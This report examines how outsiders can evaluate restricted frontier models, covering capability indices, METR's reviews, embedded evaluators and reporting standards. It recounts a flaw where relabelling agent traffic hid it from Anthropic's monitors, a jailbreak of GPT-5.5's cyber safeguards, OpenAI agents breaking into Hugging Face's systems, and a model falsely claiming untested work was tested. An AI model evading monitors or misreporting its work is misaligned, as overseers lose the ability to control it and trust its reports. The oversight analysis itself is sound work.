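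These would be serious faults in a colleague, and they support Anthropic's view that the model can't yet replace its staff, but the examples are weaker as a measurement of its ability. The five groups add up to 73 uses, or about 8% of the sample if none overlap, but there is no matching figure for human engineers, who also sometimes claim to have tested things they haven't. The sample also contains only work that staff chose to give the model, so it doesn't test the limits of what the model can do. A model that makes many mistakes could still replace people if a second copy caught most of them, since the policy allows for a factor of five in cost.

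Outsiders can read the five examples but not the other 881 transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic quoted no specific cases. It described the model's weaknesses in general terms and called them more modest than those of some earlier models.

### The capability index

To look for acceleration, Anthropic uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It is a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In a common form, it assumes that a model of ability θ gets this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty b:

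> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a sets how sharply the score rises with ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so models that took different tests can be compared.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.29, with a 95% interval from 157.32 to 165.39. The highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.91. Both models were above the earlier trend line by similar amounts. Anthropic reasoned that if AI were speeding up its own development, each new model would be further above the line than the last, so it concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump.

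This argument is reasonable, but two months is a short time to detect a change of pace. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is set at 130 on the scale, and Anthropic's best models have gained about 1.3 points a month on average since then. At that rate, Mythos 5 should have scored 2.6 points higher than Mythos Preview, and at double the rate, 5.2 points higher. The measured gain was 2.4 points, but its margin of error is also about 5.2 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. Under that assumption, a doubled pace would have to last about four months before the extra gain exceeded the margin of error. It might take less time, because the models share many benchmarks and their errors probably cancel in part. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

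The scores also change as Anthropic adds models and benchmarks. By September, the estimate for Mythos 5 had fallen by about three quarters of its June lead over Mythos Preview, to 159.46. Opus 5 was then at 160.73 and Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, both well within the margin of error.

Outsiders can't recalculate the index because it uses Anthropic's internal benchmark results. Epoch's public version covers some of the same models, but the scores aren't directly comparable.

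### Measures that stay inside the company

Anthropic also keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, based on productivity estimates and records of usage and output. In June it concluded that the speed-up was meaningful but well short of a sustained doubling, and came mostly from engineering and less from research judgement. It withholds most of these measures for competitive reasons.

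Productivity figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality.

In September, Anthropic reported results from CoBench, an internal test that could again show that a model was unable to replace the company's research staff. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, slightly worse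 than Opus 5 and somewhat better than Mythos 5.

CoBench is closer to real work than the older tasks, and its answers are unlikely to be on the internet. But nobody outside Anthropic can run it, because it consists of the company's private records. It also has an elicitation problem like the one with Opus 4.8's training code. Anthropic's staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, yet Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company suggests this may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations, though it doesn't think they had much effect on the absolute score.

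The most detailed account is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, but the company redacted many of the leading indicators from the public version. It assessed the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because the task tests had saturated and it saw early signs of potential acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the report describes an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, so outsiders can't test even a restricted version.

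The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic also asked a Claude model, which had more information than the public, to review its assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. The incident concerned alignment, not automated research, but a reader of the public version couldn't have made either criticism.

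### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

METR has examined Anthropic's judgements on automated research several times, with different access each time. It first examined the company's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Most of the task tests were already saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

In the survey, 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring. They also read on the form that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and that it concerned abilities "we don't expect to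 see".

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

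METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration. Even if a model can't replace researchers entirely, it might speed up progress enormously by carrying out all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate, but still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

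### METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 through Anthropic's API on 38 software tasks, some of which centred on research and development. According to METR's summary, which Anthropic published in the system card, the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview but sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise.

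METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities using the software tasks, and said it would need to develop more hard ones to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It found its results consistent with progress roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

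This is useful independent evidence against substitution. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a model that cannot fully automate a project of several weeks could still halve the time the project takes.

METR had more to work with for Mythos 5.1. Over ten business days, it had access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview an employee who tracks AI research ability. METR added three tests of its own:

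| Test | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Trains a small language model as fast as possible under tight limits | Markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
| Sunlight | Does open-ended research and writes a report | Below expert level |
| LMCA | Reasons about conceptual arguments | Below expert level |

The speedrun result was consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model fell short of experts on the tests that need the most judgement. METR reached the same conclusion about projects lasting several weeks as it had for Mythos 5, but expected Mythos 5.1 to speed up researchers noticeably.

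METR also used a source it couldn't disclose to gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so readers can't fully check that part of its judgement. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. So when Anthropic calls METR's findings consistent with its own decision, it means that the two agree about the model's abilities, not that METR audited the decision.

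### A newer measure of how much work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

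The change in six months is striking, but the 26% can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If the shares measure working time, and Claude did the 26% instantly while nothing else got faster, the pace would rise by about 35%. If Claude also made the roughly 64% of work at AL3 1.5 times as fast, the pace would almost double. Whether Anthropic is near its acceleration threshold depends mostly on how much time AI saves on the AL3 work, which the index doesn't measure.

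The index describes Anthropic's work as a whole and doesn't test any single model. The company built it from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method for such measures and the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced.

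### Who can check what

| Evidence | Model tested | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research tasks | Mythos 5 | The published scores |
| Sample of 886 uses | A nearly final version of Mythos 5 | Five examples |
| Capability index | Mythos 5, later Mythos 5.1 | The trend, roughly, against Epoch's public index |
| Internal productivity measures | The models Anthropic's staff use | A few published figures |
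| CoBench | Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Almost nothing |
| METR's tests | Mythos 5 before release, and Mythos 5.1 | METR's published summaries |
| R&D Automation Index | Claude models in use at Anthropic | The published shares |

Anthropic produced most of this evidence from material that only it has. Much of that would be true without any restriction, because customers can't see a company's internal records. But the restriction makes public experience, which METR relied on for Opus 4.6, a weaker source of evidence. Many skilled people had tried that model on their own work for months, which no test team can match. Fable 5's filter is meant to send requests to build a pretraining pipeline to an Opus model, so a lack of reports that Fable 5 has automated this work is weaker evidence that the underlying model can't do it.

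### Do unrestricted versions for evaluators solve the problem?

One reply is that the evaluators who matter for the safety assessment don't use the restricted product. METR didn't use it in its tests, and the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Mythos 5. So a customer's difficulty with Fable 5 needn't weaken that assessment.

But METR had the stronger model and still couldn't determine the limits of its abilities. It didn't have hard enough tasks, enough time, or enough information about how the model performs inside the company. For Mythos 5.1, METR got more of that information from Anthropic, which also had an interest in the answer. This assessment requires an unrestricted model, but access to one isn't enough. Proposals to place evaluators inside the developer are meant to address this.

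Giving a few organisations access also can't replace testing by many. METR could try three tests of its own in ten working days. If it missed a way of getting much better research out of Mythos 5.1, hardly anyone else could find it.

### How much AI research does the filter affect?

Another reply is that the restriction is too narrow to matter, since Anthropic says it should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The company's examples of typical work give this some support, because none of them involved building a pretraining pipeline or designing a chip. It described four sessions in which its staff used the model, chosen because their estimated value was close to the median for their type of work. The model translated safety test prompts, made two search tools optional in a coding product, ran a test of fiction writing, and built tools for an experiment with steering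 vectors.

The filter's narrowness matters more for judging substitution than for judging acceleration. A model would have to be good at every essential part of the job to replace the whole research staff. If Fable 5 shows poor judgement on research questions that its filter doesn't restrict, even with strong elicitation, that is good evidence that Mythos 5 can't replace the staff either. An outsider can therefore argue against substitution without seeing any answers on restricted subjects.

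There is no such shortcut for acceleration. A model that was mediocre at most research but excellent at making large training runs more efficient could still speed up progress a great deal, and that skill is in the restricted area. Two of Anthropic's five published tasks, speeding up a kernel and speeding up the training of a language model, are also close to that area. Anthropic ran the tasks on Mythos 5 and published no scores for Fable 5, so its results don't show how often the filter would interfere.

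For now, outsiders have one good substitute, Opus 5. It has no limit on help with frontier AI development, and it is about as capable as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own index. It also did better than Mythos 5.1 on CoBench. Anyone can run the restricted kinds of task on Opus 5 to get a fair idea of what Mythos 5 could do in June.

This will work less well as newer models improve, because Anthropic has put the restriction on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on METR's speedrun, but a customer may not see that improvement in Fable 5.1, because its classifier might treat the fast training of a small model as frontier development. The customer can find out by running the speedrun and counting the fallbacks.

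## Who should test the unrestricted model, and what should developers report?

An evaluator mainly needs an unrestricted copy of Mythos 5 to find out how well it can attack a network. To find out whether the model is speeding up Anthropic's research, the evaluator also needs access to Anthropic's records and staff. Both jobs count as independent evaluation, but they carry different risks.

### What each form of access can establish

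For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

Other evaluators now work inside the companies. METR has staff at Anthropic. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

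| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | Example | Security or misuse risk | What the evaluator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves, and limits on the unfiltered score | Vals AI's runs of Fable 5 | No more than any customer poses | That the product stays the same after the test |
| Classifiers off | What the released weights do, including their refusals | UK AISI's simulated attacks with Mythos 5 | A stolen login exposes the skills the filters hide | That the filters really are off |
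| Helpful-only or similar version | What the model does when it doesn't refuse | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | A thief gets a model that agrees to help | That it is as capable as the released version |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out more ability | UK AISI's auditing game, on open models | A user can train refusals away | That the training service works as described |
| Weights or activations | Whether internal signals suggest concealment | Goodfire at OpenAI | Theft of the model itself | Which versions the developer hands over |
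| A place inside the company | How the model affects real work, and whether safeguards run as described | METR at Anthropic | Leaks of trade secrets | Which records and staff it gets to see |

An evaluator can test some of these assumptions. If a developer claims that the classifiers are off, the evaluator can send requests that the public product reliably blocks and see whether they get through.

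Evaluators who work inside a company don't always get access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators couldn't query the model involved. An evaluator with hard tasks, a good budget and API access to a helpful-only version would be better placed to test hacking ability than a team inside the company without that access. Charnock and colleagues likewise think that pre-release tests of a finished model typically need only an API.

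Deep access can be safer when evaluators work on site. A remote evaluator needs login details that someone could steal, and access to activations, fine-tuning or weights gives an attacker more to exploit. On site, the evaluator can use the developer's own computers in a secure room.

### The case for embedded evaluators

Charnock and Williams wrote the paper at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They define an embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The best evidence for the idea comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

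The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. METR could change a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic, and the monitors would then ignore it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. No test of the model through an API would have found the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A developer should give them any information they request or explain why not. The developer could redact sensitive passages, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

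One objection is that evaluators will learn trade secrets. The paper's remedies include vetting evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Employees can often join a competitor immediately, so evaluators under these rules might be a smaller risk.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept this risk. If embedding stays voluntary, companies can avoid the risk by refusing to take part, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. That seems a good argument for making the assessments compulsory.

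The paper's three priorities are agent monitoring, agent permissions and alignment. They don't include measuring how much AI research a model can do, though embedded evaluators would have access to much of the evidence needed for that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

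Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is reasonable even if Accenture's staff are scrupulous, because their employer could lose a partner over a critical report.

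The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space, but that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

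METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In a separate study, begun before the embedding and published in November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had interviewed researchers and seen benchmark scores for unreleased models. The speedup is close to Anthropic's acceleration threshold, but part of it could come from more chips or staff, which the threshold doesn't count. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the exact amount was hard to determine. He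 promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

Anthropic redacted much of the study. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one for withholding how much of the speed-up comes from AI, which is the figure readers need to judge the threshold.

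OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

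Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information to protect intellectual property. That exception could cover nearly everything about how OpenAI trains a model. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

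Employees may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees on the grounds that they broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

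These are useful studies by capable groups, but they reveal much less than an employee could see. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four groups has the task of measuring how much AI research an unrestricted model can do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, whose Appendix 3.5 commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The code is more specific about monitoring after release, for which signatories should give some outside evaluators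 the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. But developers still have a good deal of discretion over who gets this access and on what terms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the developer's own account, and this requirement doesn't give outside evaluators access to the model.

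A newer Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties, and to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. This kind of audit checks procedures, so a developer whose framework never promised outsiders an unrestricted model could apparently pass without letting anyone test one.

The US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements that companies can leave at any time. The Next Web reports that no statute requires evaluation before release and that the centre can't delay a launch. Its work can still be valuable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was structured, and later found two previously unknown security holes in the released product. Combined with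 another technique, these allowed an attack that worked about half the time.

### Trusted access for researchers

Most people who might find something interesting in an unrestricted model will never work at METR or a government institute. Trusted access programmes are meant for some of these people. Anthropic has such programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations, but has announced none for people who study AI development.

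Vetting tends to favour large institutions, which have secure computers, lawyers to sign agreements and a name the developer recognises. A doctoral student or a three-person nonprofit may have none of these. This is a particular problem in AI safety, where small groups do much of the independent testing.

An organisation's size is also a poor guide to risk in AI research. A large hospital that asks about viruses probably has a legitimate reason, but the largest organisations that ask how to train a model across thousands of chips are the competitors that Anthropic's restriction targets. A small group with a few dozen chips couldn't use the answer to build a frontier model. A programme for AI research could therefore vet each project and its available computing power, and limit the number of requests. A rival might still pose as an academic or buy the answers from one, but a low limit would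 make this slow.

Researchers could also send their tests to the developer, which would run them on the unrestricted model and return the scores. Charnock and colleagues report a similar suggestion from Apollo for models still in training. This needs no vetting, because the model's answers never leave the company. Researchers would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly, but they could check part of the result. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score about the same on tasks that don't trigger the public product's classifiers, so a large gap on those tasks would show that the test conditions differed. The developer would see the questions, though, so this method wouldn't work for benchmarks whose owners keep them private.

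### A minimum report for a restricted model

Readers need a few facts to interpret the score, whoever runs the test. The last column below gives these facts for the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 of which the classifier flags.

| Item | Why readers need it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Products with the same weights can behave differently, and developers change them after release | Public model, with its version name and the test dates |
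| Safeguards active | Filters, hidden instructions and trained refusals can each lower a score | Classifiers on, standard system prompt, refusals not removed |
| Trigger rate for each benchmark | It determines how far the filtered score could be from the unfiltered one | 30 of 100 tasks |
| Treatment of blocked tasks | The choice can change the score by many points | 49% with blocks as failures, 58% with fallback |
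| Fallback model | Its answers are part of the score | An older model, which solved 9 of the 30 |
| Paired result, where possible | It measures directly how much the filter hides | 67% with the filter off |
| Elicitation effort | A low score means little after a weak attempt | One attempt per task, default prompt, no further training, plus tokens and staff hours |

An outside tester can fill in every row except the paired result. Anthropic's published Terminal-Bench result for Fable 5 already includes most of this information, including the trigger rate, the fallback model and the score for Mythos 5, so the report is practical to produce.

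Reports should identify the model version and test date more carefully than they usually do. UK AISI experts took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns, but that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. Without the version and date, a reader might apply the institute's result to a product it never fully tested, or mistake OpenAI's later claim for an independent finding.

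Paired runs cost money, and a developer doesn't need one for every benchmark. If the classifier flags 2 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the missing answers can change the score by at most 2 points. When a model solves two thirds of the 100 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a paired run would reveal almost nothing. A paired run is worth the expense if the classifier flags 30% of the tasks.

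A developer could also make its report misleading by tuning its classifiers to ignore well-known benchmarks. The trigger rate would then be low on the published tests but high in customers' work. Independent testers can check for this by writing new tasks on the same subjects and comparing the trigger rates on the two sets.

### What developers can reasonably keep secret

The minimum report does not require developers to disclose a classifier's threshold, its training examples or the exact wording that gets past it, any of which would help attackers. An attacker learns very little from a trigger rate of 30%, and anyone can measure that rate on a public benchmark when the filter is visible. The case for secrecy is stronger for a list of flagged tasks from a private test, because the list could reveal where the filter's boundary lies. For private tests, totals give readers enough information.

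Reporting on elicitation needs similar care, because a full account would include the prompts that got the model's best work on weapons or hacking, and publishing those would help people misuse it. Developers can instead report the number of attempts, the computing power and the staff hours, which show how hard the testers tried without revealing what worked.

Publishing paired results can also do some harm, since thieves can learn from a large gap that the unrestricted weights are worth stealing. But Anthropic has already published Mythos 5's success rate at attacking a browser, which gives thieves far more reason to steal the weights than a score on chip design would. For AI research, the developer can publish both scores and withhold the model's solutions, so a rival learns that a faster training program exists but not how to write it.

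Some evidence must still stay confidential, but someone other than the developer should see it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' claims against non-public information at four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. An auditor could inspect the flagged tasks, the prompts and the classifier settings, then publicly confirm that the trigger rates and paired scores are accurate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work and stresses that internal teams know their own systems best. That knowledge is also why an auditor needs access to those teams.
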